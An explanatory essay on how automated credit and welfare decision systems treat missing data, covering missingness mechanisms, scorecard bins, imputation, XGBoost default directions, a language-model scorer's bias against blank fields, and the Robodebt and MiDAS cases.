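# How automated decision systems should treat missing data

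## What missing data is and what a system can do about it

Automated decision systems score, approve or flag people based on recorded facts. A *missing value* is a fact that a system's designers meant it to use but that it lacks in a particular case. Statisticians have mostly treated missing values as an estimation problem, asking how to get a sound average or regression from incomplete data. A decision system faces a further difficulty because a person is waiting for an answer.

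A hospital technician who moved to the United States two years ago and earns a steady salary applies for a car loan. The lender asks a credit bureau for a report, but there is none, so the lender knows nothing about the technician as a borrower. Experian's *Is No Credit Better Than Bad Credit?*, a consumer guide from one of the three national bureaus, gives the usual reasons: most people without a score have never borrowed or used a credit card, and credit obtained abroad does not appear on American reports.

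Suppose instead that the technician took out a credit card four months ago and has paid every bill on time. The lender now has a little information, none of it bad, but the outcome may well be the same. FICO, the company behind the most common American credit score, needs six months of activity before it can produce a score. In both cases the lender gets no score, and a lender that requires one refuses the technician.

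A lender may refuse an applicant with no credit history just as it would refuse one with a string of missed payments. Roughly one in eight American adults have no credit score, and *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, objects that lenders "treat those with no past behavior as those with poor past behavior". The refusal letter does record the difference. The first sample letter in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the US regulator the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has one box for "No credit file" and another for "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others".

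### How a scoring system reaches a decision

A scoring system has four parts. The inputs $x$ are the recorded facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and the age of the oldest account. A model fitted to past customers' histories turns the inputs into a predicted probability $p(x)$ of some bad outcome, such as falling 90 days behind on payments. The threshold $t$ is the highest acceptable probability. The action is to refuse the applicant if $p(x) > t$ and approve them otherwise. Many lenders show points instead of a probability, with more points for safer applicants, but the decision works the same way.

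The probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. With a threshold of 10 percent, the system refuses an applicant at 12 percent whether that figure summarises fifteen years of accounts or is what the model returns for an empty file.

### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a blank field in a record that otherwise exists, but even this can mean several things. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (Hind, Wei and Zhang, 2020) describes the three codes for a gap in data that FICO released on about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit: no record, no usable accounts, and condition not met. In one field, the third code most likely means that the applicant had no delinquency in seven years, which is a good sign. A public copy of the data on OpenML, a repository of datasets, merges all three codes into a single "missing" value, so a clean history looks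 the same as an empty one. Some blanks have nothing to do with the applicant. *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016) traces gaps in mortgage records partly to incomplete information from borrowers and partly to reporting errors by the firms that made or serviced the loans.

A record can also be absent altogether, as the technician's is. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) separate adults with no credit record, the *credit invisible*, from those whose record is too short or too old to score. The second kind of record is a *thin file*. What an absence means depends on *record completeness*, which is whether the source lists every fact of the relevant kind. If a register holds every court judgment in a country, a person who isn't listed has no judgment against them there. A credit bureau's files don't list every debt, because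 loans from abroad never reach them.

A case can also have every field filled and still be unlike anything in the training data. A lender whose model was trained on salaried employees may receive a complete application from someone who earns a year's income in one fishing season. The model will return a probability, but the application lies outside its *data coverage*, the range of cases that the training data represent well enough to support a prediction. Developers sometimes narrow that range while cleaning data. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which uses the FICO home equity data, drops 557 records without bureau information, so the 9,443 it keeps include nobody like the technician.

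The last kind of missing data is missing outcomes. A lender learns whether people repay only by lending to them, so its data contain *selective labels*, which are outcomes that exist only for cases approved by a past decision. A lender that has always refused applicants without a score has no record of how they would have repaid, and it won't get one by continuing to refuse them. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) imagines a population whose recorded facts are all alike. Outcomes are known for a quarter of the cases, and those outcomes are split evenly between two possible results. A model that always predicts the first result and a model that always predicts the second do equally well on the known cases, but which is better overall depends on the unknown outcomes of the other three quarters.

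One applicant's case can have all of these gaps at once, and they need different remedies. A payslip fills a blank income field, but no document the technician could bring would show how a group that never received loans would have repaid them.

### Rubin's three mechanisms

The standard classification of missing values goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. We can state the conditions using $m$ for the pattern of gaps in a case, $y_{obs}$ for the values that this pattern leaves visible, and $y_{mis}$ for the values it hides, which exist but which the analyst cannot see.

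| Mechanism | Condition | In words | Example: a blank income field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | $P(m \mid y_{obs}, y_{mis}) = P(m)$ | The chance of a gap depends on no value, visible or hidden | A server fault wipes one entry in a hundred |
| Missing at random (MAR) | $P(m \mid y_{obs}, y_{mis}) = P(m \mid y_{obs})$ | Among cases with the same visible values, the chance of a gap does not depend on the hidden ones | The form skips the question for applicants under 25, and every file shows the applicant's age |
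| Missing not at random (MNAR) | $P(m \mid y_{obs}, y_{mis}) \neq P(m \mid y_{obs})$ for some values | Even among cases with the same visible values, the chance of a gap depends on the hidden ones | Low earners leave the field empty more often than high earners of the same age |

The name "missing at random" (MAR) misleads many readers, since a form that skips everyone under 25 is not random in the ordinary sense. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) notes that critics have objected to both the names and the opacity of the assumptions behind them. It also explains that MAR matters because it is the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps and still draw correct inferences. Before 1976, researchers commonly assumed that gaps arose totally at random.

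The table's definitions differ slightly from Rubin's. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's paper never mentioned MCAR, and that its definition of MAR covered only the pattern of gaps that occurred in a dataset. Most later authors require the equality for every pattern that could occur. This stronger version suits a system that will keep processing new applicants with new combinations of gaps. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, adopt it because it is the version that makes estimates converge on the truth as samples grow.

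*Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) states that inspecting the data cannot establish that MAR holds. Doing so would require the missing values, so the case for MAR has to come from knowledge of how the gaps arise. MAR also holds only relative to a chosen set of variables. Deleting age from the files in the table's second example makes the gaps MNAR, because young applicants tend to earn less and no remaining variable accounts for the link between low income and a blank. Adding a variable can also violate MAR. In survey data from Stockholm, Mathur and colleagues concluded that including income in the analysis introduced a violation and pulled the estimated effects toward zero.

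A lender usually wants to know instead whether the gap helps to predict repayment. When it does, the gap is an example of *informative missingness*. Gaps can be informative even when they are MAR. If applicants under 25 default more often, the blank income field in the second example predicts default, although it adds nothing once the lender looks at age. Rubin's scheme does not cover the fishing-season applicant, whose file has no gaps, but it does extend to selective labels, where the missing value is the outcome itself. MAR would then mean that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same recorded facts, which is a strong assumption if loan officers acted on anything they did not write down.

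### What a system can do with a gap

*Counting the gap as risk* takes the least effort. The system treats the missing value as a reason to expect the bad outcome, so the applicant is refused or charged more. The lender also loses interest from people who would have repaid, but no one can add up this loss because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

*Filling in a value*, or imputation, replaces the missing value with an estimate, such as the median income for the applicant's occupation. Under MAR, careful imputation gives sound estimates for a population, but it does not make the figure right for one person. An applicant whose income is far from the median is judged on a figure that fits somebody else. It is common to add an indicator column that holds 1 if the value is missing and 0 if not, as *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* does for less important fields. This column shows which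 values are estimates, but the model can also learn from it to treat a missing value as a sign of risk.

A *neutral default* is a preset treatment that counts a missing value neither for nor against the person. One credit scorecard in *A Quadratic Programming Solution to the FICO Credit Scoring Problem* (2020) fixes the weight for "NO INFORMATION" at zero. In one fit, the weights for recorded values of the same characteristic range from −0.359 to 0.072. With a neutral default, the lender can't use the missing value to predict whether someone will default. If people with missing values default more often, the lender takes the losses and may pass them on to other borrowers.

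The system can also *ask for the fact*, from the applicant or from another source. The CFPB tells consumers, for example, that lenders may request permission to look at their bank transactions. Answering takes the applicant time and gives up some privacy, and it is hardest for people who have no such records. The regulator's sample letter for incomplete applications lists the missing information and sets a deadline after which the lender will stop considering the application, so failing to reply has much the same result as being refused.

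To *abstain* is to withhold an automatic decision on a case. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived a rule for when withholding a decision does less harm than the expected error. When a lender's system abstains, the lender avoids a mistake, but the applicant still has no loan. If nobody then reviews the application, the applicant bears all the harm.

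To *defer* is to hand the case to another decision-maker fixed in advance, usually a human reviewer. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* describes early users of credit scoring whose models approved and rejected the clear cases, while credit managers studied those in between. Deferring takes staff time and makes the applicant wait. Reviewers also make errors, and the same article describes credit managers who refused Black veterans regardless of evidence that they could repay. Still, FICO argues that a low score can deprive people of a second chance through manual underwriting, in which a person assesses the application. If so, a score based on a thin file could leave someone worse off than no score. FICO has a commercial interest in saying this, since its rival VantageScore can score people after a single month of history.

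To *escalate* is to interrupt a task and pass a decision or a question to someone with more authority or information. A clerk or a software agent halfway through the technician's file might stop to ask a senior underwriter whether a foreign credit report will do. This takes up the underwriter's time and makes the applicant wait. Escalation responds to a problem found during the work, whereas deferral follows a route set in advance.

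### Coverage and risk

*Coverage* and *risk* each have two meanings in the literature on these choices. *Coverage* can refer to the training data, as above. In research on selective prediction, which studies models that may decline to answer, it is the share of cases the model answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also calls this share "participation". *Risk* to a lender is the chance that a borrower defaults, while in selective prediction it is the model's average loss on the cases it answers.

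In what follows, *data coverage* refers only to the training data, and *risk* to the predicted chance of the bad outcome. The share of cases that the system decides itself is the *automation rate*. The share of wrong decisions among those cases is the *error rate on decided cases*, which equals the literature's "selective risk" when every error counts the same. If $g(x) = 1$ when the system decides and $0$ when it does not, $f(x)$ is its decision and $y$ the correct one, then

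$$\text{automation rate} = P(g(x) = 1), \qquad \text{error rate on decided cases} = P(f(x) \neq y \mid g(x) = 1).$$

Suppose a system receives 1,000 applications, decides 800 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its automation rate is 80 percent and its error rate on decided cases is 5 percent. Under a stricter rule, it might decide 600 and get 15 wrong, for an automation rate of 60 percent and an error rate of 2.5 percent. Neither rate measures what happens to the 400 people whose cases the system left undecided, and a lender could reach the lower error rate by sending every applicant with little credit history to a queue that nobody reads.

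## How a missing value turns into a high risk score

A scoring system has to score every applicant, even when it lacks some of their information, so something has to stand in for each missing value. Sometimes a developer chooses the substitute. Often an algorithm learns it from past cases, or the software's default handling of empty fields determines it.

### The "missing" bin in a scorecard

A credit scorecard sorts each recorded fact into ranges, called bins, and gives every bin a number of points. Applicants who lack the fact usually get a bin of their own. The points commonly come from the bin's *weight of evidence*, which compares how often good and bad borrowers fall into it. SAS's *The HPBIN Procedure*, the manual for a statistical program, gives a formula that for loans amounts to

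$$\text{WoE} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of all repaid loans that fall in the bin}}{\text{share of all defaulted loans that fall in the bin}}\right).$$

A negative weight means that the bin holds more than its share of defaults.

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans, and 500 of them ended in default. The bureau had no file on 200 of the borrowers, and 30 of those 200 defaulted. The "no file" bin then holds 170 of the 9,500 repaid loans and 30 of the 500 defaults, so

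$$\text{WoE} = \ln\left(\frac{170/9{,}500}{30/500}\right) = -1.21.$$

Before the scorecard takes the file into account, the odds of default are 500 to 9,500, or about 0.053, a probability of 5 percent. A weight of −1.21 multiplies those odds by $e^{1.21}$, or about 3.35, which raises them to 0.176, a probability of 15 percent. A lender with a threshold of 10 percent will refuse the hospital technician from the previous section unless other facts lower that probability.

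The 15 percent is the default rate among the 200 borrowers, 30 of whom defaulted. Scorecards with several characteristics multiply each weight by a fitted coefficient, so the shift can be smaller or larger than this.

Because there were only thirty defaults, the 95 percent sampling interval for the default rate is wide, from about 10 to 20 percent. This corresponds to weights between about −0.75 and −1.56. If the rate were about 10 percent, borrowers without a file would be right at the lender's threshold.

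The interval covers only sampling error and assumes that today's applicants come from the same population as the 200, which may not be true. The lender approved all 200, perhaps because they had large deposits or a relative who guaranteed the loan, and it has no outcomes for the people it turned away (the problem of selective labels). The reasons for having no file can also change. If most of the 200 were students and most of today's applicants without a file are salaried immigrants, the weight is based on the wrong group. A new matching program at the bureau could also put people in the bin because someone misspelled their address.

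According to Stitch Fix's *Data Exploration with Weight of Evidence and Information Value in R* (2015), one advantage of the method is that it handles missing values without imputation and measures how well they predict the outcome. The usual measure for a whole characteristic is its *information value*. For each bin, an analyst subtracts the bin's share of all defaults from its share of all repaid loans and multiplies the difference by the bin's weight, then adds up the products. Here the total is only about 0.05, because just 2 percent of borrowers had no file. Credit analysts conventionally call a value that low weak. A developer who ranks characteristics by information value could easily overlook one that triples the predicted risk for the people it affects.

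The weight can also be impossible to calculate when a bin is very small. Feature-engine's *Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, a guide to a Python library, warns that the weight is undefined when a category contains only one of the two outcomes. If eight borrowers had no file and all eight repaid, the formula divides by zero. The developer then has to add a small constant or merge the bin with another, and merging it with the riskiest bin would give these eight good borrowers the worst points on the scorecard.

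A bin can also be empty. In 2021 the GitHub user GabrielSGoncalves posted an example scorecard on which more points mean more risk. Applicants with a car get −0.946 points and those without one get 8.919. A missing answer gets 5.747, which corresponds to a neutral weight of zero, but only because none of the 125,955 applicants in the data had left the field blank.

### Missingness indicators and code numbers

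In a logistic regression, the standard model for credit scoring, the indicator column from the previous section, or *missingness indicator*, gets its own coefficient:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a + b\,x + c\,m.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of default, $x$ is the recorded or filled-in value, and $m$ is the indicator. If the lender in the example fits a model with only the indicator, $c$ is 1.25. The predicted odds of default for borrowers without a file are then 3.5 times those for borrowers with one, and their predicted probability of default is again 15 percent.

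When the model includes other variables, $c$ measures only what the missing value adds to them. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) examines census records in which 1,843 people have no recorded occupation. Only 10 percent of them earn more than 50,000 dollars, compared with 25 percent of everyone else, so on its own an indicator for missing occupation would strongly lower the predicted chance of a high income. But these people are also much younger or much older than the rest, and they work an average of 32 hours a week instead of 41. In a model that already includes age and hours, the indicator would explain less. In the same records, a missing country of birth has no detectable relation to income, so its indicator would get a coefficient near zero.

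The coefficient also depends on the rules in force when the data were collected. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) compares applicants to a master's programme using about 400 variables, including missingness indicators. The programme did not require standardised test scores in 2020 or 2021. The paper's comparison covers only 2023 and 2024, but suppose an admissions model were trained on the two earlier years. Its coefficient for a missing score would reflect how applicants without scores fared when anyone could leave them out. The model would then apply that coefficient to anyone with a blank score in a year when the programme expected one.

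Instead of adding an indicator column, some developers fill the empty field with a code number. *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026) prepares two public loan datasets this way, writing −1 for missing values so that a model can learn from the fact that they are missing. For instance, a missing bureau score marks a customer with little credit history. A decision tree can separate −1 from the real scores and learn a default rate for just those customers, but a logistic regression without an indicator treats −1 as a real score.

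Coding a missing credit score as −1 can penalize an applicant far more than the worst real score would. *Credit EDA* (2024) summarizes an external credit score in data from Home Credit, a consumer lender. The score runs from 0.001 to 0.896, with an average of 0.511, and higher scores indicate safer borrowers. The worst recorded score is 0.51 below the average, while −1 is 1.51 below it. In a logistic regression that uses the score without transforming it, an applicant with no score would get about three times the penalty, in log-odds, of the applicant with the worst recorded score.

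Code numbers can also distort a column unintentionally. The same dataset records when each applicant's current job began, in days relative to the application. The median is −1,213, or just over three years before the application. But 18 percent of applicants have the value 365,243, which would literally mean that they start work a thousand years after applying. Almost exactly the same share are pensioners, so the number evidently means "no current job". These values pull the column's average up to 63,815 days, or about 175 years after the application.

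### The branch that XGBoost learns

XGBoost, a program that many lenders use, builds hundreds of small decision trees and adds up their results. Each tree contains a series of questions, such as whether the applicant's oldest account is less than 24 months old, and each answer sends the applicant left or right. An applicant without a credit file has no answer to that question. Chen and Guestrin (2016), who introduced the program in *XGBoost*, gave every question a *default direction* for missing answers. While building the tree, the algorithm tries sending all applicants with no answer left, then right, and keeps whichever direction fits the training data better.

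We can follow this with the same 10,000 loans. Suppose that of the 9,800 borrowers with a file, 1,800 had accounts younger than 24 months and 180 of them defaulted. The other 8,000 had older accounts, and 290 of them defaulted. The algorithm scores each possible split by its gain. Leaving out the penalties that XGBoost adds to keep trees simple, this is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G_L^2}{H_L} + \frac{G_R^2}{H_R} - \frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{H_L+H_R}\right).$$

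$G$ is the number of defaults the model currently predicts in a branch minus the number that occurred, and $H$ is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the loans in that branch. If the model starts by giving every borrower a 5 percent chance of default, it predicts 10 defaults among the 200 borrowers without a file. There were 30, so $G = -20$. For the young accounts $G = -90$, and for the old ones $G = +110$.

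| Where the 200 no-file loans go | Default rate among young accounts | Default rate among old accounts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With young accounts | 10.5% (210 of 2,000) | 3.6% (290 of 8,000) | 79.6 |
| With old accounts | 10.0% (180 of 1,800) | 3.9% (320 of 8,200) | 57.8 |

The gain is higher when the blanks go with the young accounts, so that becomes the default direction. At this question, the model treats the technician as someone who has just opened a first account. Later questions may separate the two groups again and move the prediction toward 15 percent, or may send the blanks elsewhere, since each question has its own default direction.

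If everyone in the training data had a file, both directions give the same gain. XGBoost still stores one of them, and the first applicant without a file will follow it even though no repayment record supports the choice. A similar program in the Python library scikit-learn sends such an applicant to whichever branch received more training cases.

### A language model given a blank

In all the examples so far, a model learned from past loans how to weigh a missing value. Language models can score an applicant without any past loans to learn from. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) tested such a system. It relies on Jev, a commercial model that takes a written case file and a yes/no question and returns the probability of "yes".

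Ordinary code first checks the applicant's credit history for seven warning signs, such as an instalment paid five or more days late. Jev then receives the application, a summary of the history and the results of the checks, together with two questions. One asks whether the applicant's occupation and income type, in themselves, make difficulty repaying likely. The other asks whether this applicant will have difficulty repaying. The final score is the product of the two answers:

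$$r = p^{\text{occ}} \times p^{\text{cust}}.$$

The main credit test used Home Credit's 307,511 applications. According to the data notebook *home credit*, 96,391 of them (31 percent) have no occupation, and the file given to Jev lists the occupation in these cases as "not stated". Yang and colleagues found that, on the applications set aside for development, the median answer to the occupation question was 0.21 when the occupation was missing and 0.14 when the applicant had stated one.

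The score is a product, so that difference raises it by half. An applicant with a blank occupation and a customer answer of 0.40 would score 0.084. An applicant with a typical occupation would need a customer answer of 0.60 to get the same score.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the higher figure reflected the empty field rather than any occupation. They replaced it with 0.14, the median among applicants in a development sample who had stated an occupation, so a blank now counts as a typical job. They did the same for a second lender, Lending Club, where 6.7 percent of loans had no job title and the substitute was 0.06. The section on neutral defaults discusses how to choose such a value.

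Home Credit also recorded which applicants had payment difficulties, meaning that they paid at least one of the first instalments more than a set number of days late. About 8.1 percent of all applicants had such difficulties. The figure was about 6.5 percent among those with no occupation on file and about 8.8 percent among those who stated one. A missing occupation was therefore associated with slightly lower risk on average, but Jev's answers treated it as a sign of higher risk.

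Pensioners probably explain much of this. They make up 18 percent of all applicants, they have no current occupation to state, and only about 5.4 percent of them had payment difficulties. They also complicate Yang and colleagues' explanation, because the occupation question also asked about income type, which the file does state. Some of the higher rating may be Jev's response to the word "pensioner" rather than to the blank. Comparing pensioners with people who have a job but left the occupation blank would help settle this, but the paper does not include that comparison.

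The paper also does not measure the effect of the correction, because all of its results for the occupation answer already include the substituted value. It measures accuracy as the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen applicant with payment difficulties above one without, where 0.5 is guessing. The full system reached 0.628 on Home Credit and the customer answer alone reached 0.627, so the corrected occupation answer made no clear difference to the overall ranking. An uncorrected answer might have made the ranking worse, and it could have moved many of the 96,391 people within the ranking without changing overall accuracy much.

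The correction also doesn't change the customer answer. Jev answers both questions in a single call from the same file, so its input still includes "not stated" when it estimates whether the applicant will repay. Any penalty for the missing occupation in that estimate remains in the score. A developer could test for this by deleting the occupation from complete applications, running them again and comparing the scores. The section on evaluation covers this kind of test.

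Yang and colleagues trained conventional models on Home Credit's repayment records and gave a missing occupation its own category, so the models could learn that borrowers with no occupation listed repaid better. A logistic regression trained on 3,000 past loans reached 0.673. That model differs from JevRisk in too many other ways for the gap in accuracy to be attributed to the treatment of blanks.

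### Filled-in values and Robodebt

Imputation, like a penalty, can make a safe applicant look risky. Suppose the technician earns 60,000 dollars a year and pays 18,000 on existing debts, or 30 percent of income. The income field is blank, so the system fills in the median of 45,000. The ratio becomes 40 percent, and a lender that allows at most 36 percent refuses the loan. Filling in zero would be even worse for a field such as income or months of credit history, where zero is the worst possible value.

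From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used average earnings to check the payments of hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, because their payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The government wanted to find people who had reported too little, but the tax office's figures from employers covered a whole year or a long period of employment. When a recipient did not supply payslips showing the fortnightly amounts, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights.

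Suppose a worker earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, loses the job, and receives benefits for the second half. The worker earned 2,000 dollars in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and correctly reports zero while on benefits. Averaging the income over the year gives 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so the worker seems to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

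To see how this became a debt, suppose a simplified benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100. The worker is entitled to the full 500 on zero income, but would be entitled to only 50 on an income of 1,000. The system would claim back the 450-dollar difference for each of 13 fortnights, a total of 5,850 dollars, from someone who owed nothing.

The yearly total is still 26,000, so a check that compares annual figures finds no error. The method also gives the right answer for anyone with steady earnings. It fails for people whose income varied during the year, which was common among recipients because many had claimed benefits after losing work.

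In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the Commonwealth conceded that a debt calculated from averaged income was not valid. When the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully asserted about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in debts against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

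### Hand-written rules and MiDAS

A system can penalise missing data without a statistical model. A lender's staff can write a rule such as "if the bureau finds no record, decline", and the computer will apply it every time.

Often nobody writes such a rule, and the refusal comes from how a programming language handles empty values. A programmer might write "if the credit score is at least 620, approve; otherwise decline". In SQL, the usual language for databases, comparing an empty value with 620 does not give a true result, so an applicant with no score is declined. If the programmer had written "if the credit score is below 620, decline; otherwise approve", the same applicant would be approved. Both versions make the same decision for every applicant who has a score, so testing only with complete records won't reveal the difference.

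The wording of the outcome can also hide what happened. In *Distance from the Truth*, a white paper from a company that sells verification services, Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues (2026) argue that an institution shouldn't describe a refusal as default risk when the problem is an ownership document that needs correcting. They also recommend keeping a field marked as unavailable when a data provider doesn't return it. If a system records both situations as "high risk", neither the applicant nor a later reviewer can see that a document would have solved the problem.

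Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared what people claiming unemployment benefits had reported with their employers' records. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if the claimant didn't reply within about ten days, it could record a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, along with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

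The missing value here was the claimant's explanation. Many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency had posted it to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. Their silence and a discrepancy that might have been an employer's mistake were enough for a fraud finding. Claimants also complained in court that the system spread quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with longer periods, so some discrepancies came from the calculation itself.

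The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015. It reviewed 22,427 of them and reported in late 2016 that 93 percent were wrong. In a wider review the following year, 44 percent of the findings that an employee had helped make were also wrong. That rate was much lower, but a reviewer with the same disputed record and unanswered questionnaire still lacks the claimant's explanation. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people harmed by the system could sue the state for damages.

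### What a developer can see by inspecting the system

Each of these systems replaces a person's missing information with information that describes someone else. The scorecard uses the default rate of 200 earlier borrowers, XGBoost uses the default rate of people with new accounts, and Robodebt used the fortnightly income of a hypothetical worker with steady pay. MiDAS treated people who had not replied as if they had no good answer. Later steps then process the substitute exactly as they would a recorded fact.

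Some of these stand-ins are easy to find, while others leave no trace in the model.

| Route | Where to look | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "Missing" bin | A row on the scorecard | Who the past borrowers in the bin were |
| Missingness indicator | A coefficient in the model | Other variables that carry part of the same effect |
| Code number such as −1 | The code that prepares the data | Nothing in the model itself identifies the number as a gap |
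| Default direction in XGBoost | Every question in every tree | The combined effect over hundreds of trees |
| Filled-in value | The code that prepares the data | Which applicants received it, unless the system keeps a flag |
| Hand-written rule | The text of the program | Comparisons that fail when a field is empty |
| Language model | No readable setting | The whole effect, until someone compares its answers |

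A credit analyst can find a weight of −1.21 on a printed scorecard and ask whether it is fair. Filled-in values and code numbers are just as easy to read, but they are in the data preparation, so someone who examines only the finished model will miss them. XGBoost's default directions are also stored openly, but no one can tell how a blank affects the final probability by reading several hundred trees. The developer has to run the same application once with the value and once with it blank. A language model has nothing comparable to read, and Yang and colleagues noticed the problem only because they compared Jev's answers for applicants with and without an occupation.

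## When the absence of information is evidence

A lender that refuses applicants for having no credit file can give reasons for it. The best argument for the policy has six premises:

1. People without a file default more often than similar people who have one.
2. A default costs the lender more than a good loan earns, so doubt should count against the applicant.
3. A credit bureau would have a file on anyone with a history of repaying loans.
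4. People who can prove something good about themselves do so, which makes silence suspicious.
5. A person with no history may be a bad borrower who has started again under a new identity.
6. A lender may hold against an applicant anything that predicts default.

Most of these are true somewhere, so the argument can succeed for one group of applicants and fail for another.

### The likelihood ratio

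Whether a gap is evidence of default depends on how often it occurs among people who go on to default and how often among people who repay. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new information arrives, gives

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{missing}, x)}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{missing}, x)} = \frac{P(\text{bad} \mid x)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(\text{missing} \mid \text{bad}, x)}{P(\text{missing} \mid \text{good}, x)}.$$

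Here $x$ stands for the facts the lender already has, and the last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds of default and a ratio of 0.5 halves them. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the gap is not evidence about default. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses the same comparison to define neutral news as a signal that is equally probable whatever the truth, and so leaves every prior belief unchanged.

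Even if having no credit file is neutral, an applicant without one looks worse than someone with a clean file. Suppose 90 percent of files are clean and the other 10 percent show late payments. People with clean files default at a rate of 4 percent, and people with late payments default at 14 percent, so the average is 5 percent. If having no file is neutral, 5 percent is also the right estimate for a person without one. That is one point above the rate for a clean file and nine points below the rate for one with late payments.

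### Job tenure and the missing file

Suppose a lender approves all of its 10,000 applicants and waits to see who repays. Of the 2,000 who have been in their jobs a short time, 10 percent default and 40 percent have no credit file. Of the 8,000 who have been in their jobs a long time, 3.75 percent default and 1 percent have no file. Within each group, people with and without files default at the same rate.

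| Job tenure | Credit file | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Missing | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Short | Present | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| Long | Missing | 80 | 3 | 3.75% |
| Long | Present | 7,920 | 297 | 3.75% |
| All | Missing | 880 | 83 | 9.4% |
| All | Present | 9,120 | 417 | 4.6% |

Once the lender knows an applicant's tenure, a missing file adds no information about default risk. Among people with short tenure, 40 percent of those who defaulted and 40 percent of those who repaid had no file. Among people with long tenure, both figures are 1 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 in each group. The bottom two rows, which show both groups combined, seem to support the lender's policy because people without files default twice as often overall. Of the 500 borrowers who defaulted, 83 had no file (16.6 percent), compared with 797 of the 9,500 who repaid (8.4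 percent), which gives a likelihood ratio of almost 2.

If the lender refuses anyone above 8 percent risk and looks only at the file, it turns away 80 people with long tenure whose risk is 3.75 percent. It also approves 1,200 people with short tenure whose risk is 10 percent. If it looked at tenure instead, it would approve the first group and refuse the second.

If a lender doesn't know any applicant's tenure, 9.4 percent is the correct estimate for an applicant without a file, and the missing file is evidence. It stops being evidence when the lender adds a question about tenure to the form.

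The Home Credit data show a similar pattern among real applicants. Pensioners account for more than half of the blank occupations. Without them, the rate of payment difficulties among people with a blank rises from 6.5 percent to about 8 percent, close to the 8.8 percent among people who stated an occupation. Pensioner status, which the file already contained, therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the original gap. Taking known facts into account can also reveal an effect that the overall figures hide, for instance if a missing file goes with higher risk among older applicants and lower risk among younger ones.

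The ratio is hard to measure in small groups. In the example, only 80 borrowers have long tenure and no file, and three of them defaulted. That is consistent with a true default rate from about 1 to about 10 percent, so a lender with these records couldn't rule out that a missing file nearly triples the odds of default in this group, or that it cuts them by three quarters.

### Doubt and the cost of a default

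Suppose a default costs the lender 10,000 dollars and a good loan earns it 1,000. The lender then breaks even on applicants with a default probability of one in eleven, or about 9 percent, which is a good reason to set the threshold $t$ at 9 percent instead of 50. These costs don't justify also raising the probability $p(x)$ for an applicant about whom the lender knows little, because that would count the cost of a default twice.

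A 5 percent estimate of default risk implies the same expected loss on a single loan whether it comes from data on a million borrowers or from guesswork. The quality of the estimate matters when a lender makes many such loans, because an error about the group affects all of them. If the true rate could be anything from 2 to 8 percent, 1,000 loans might bring anywhere from 20 to 80 defaults. A cautious lender can limit the number or size of these loans without scoring each applicant as a bad risk.

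### When "not listed" means "no"

The premise that a bureau would have a file on anyone who has repaid loans is a claim that its records are complete. Database researchers treat a fact missing from a source as false under the *closed-world assumption* and as unknown under the *open-world assumption*.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state when the closed-world reading is correct. Let $S(q)$ be the range of things a question asks about and $S(E)$ the range that the source covers. "Not listed" supports the answer "no" only if the source is complete for $S(E)$ and

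$$S(q) \subseteq S(E).$$

A source can fail this test even if it records everything it covers. For example, if the question is whether the technician has ever repaid a loan anywhere, a bureau with a record of every American loan would fail because it could miss loans from other countries.

In August 2026 Min and colleagues published CROWN-QA, a test of whether language models can tell when a missing fact means "no" and when it means "unknown". Its main part consists of 2,500 pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same question and the same facts, which never include the one in question, and only the description of the source differs. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the evidence is three other titles. The right answer is "no" when the titles are attributed to the "master index" of the proceedings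 and "unknown" when they are attributed to the "highlights digest".

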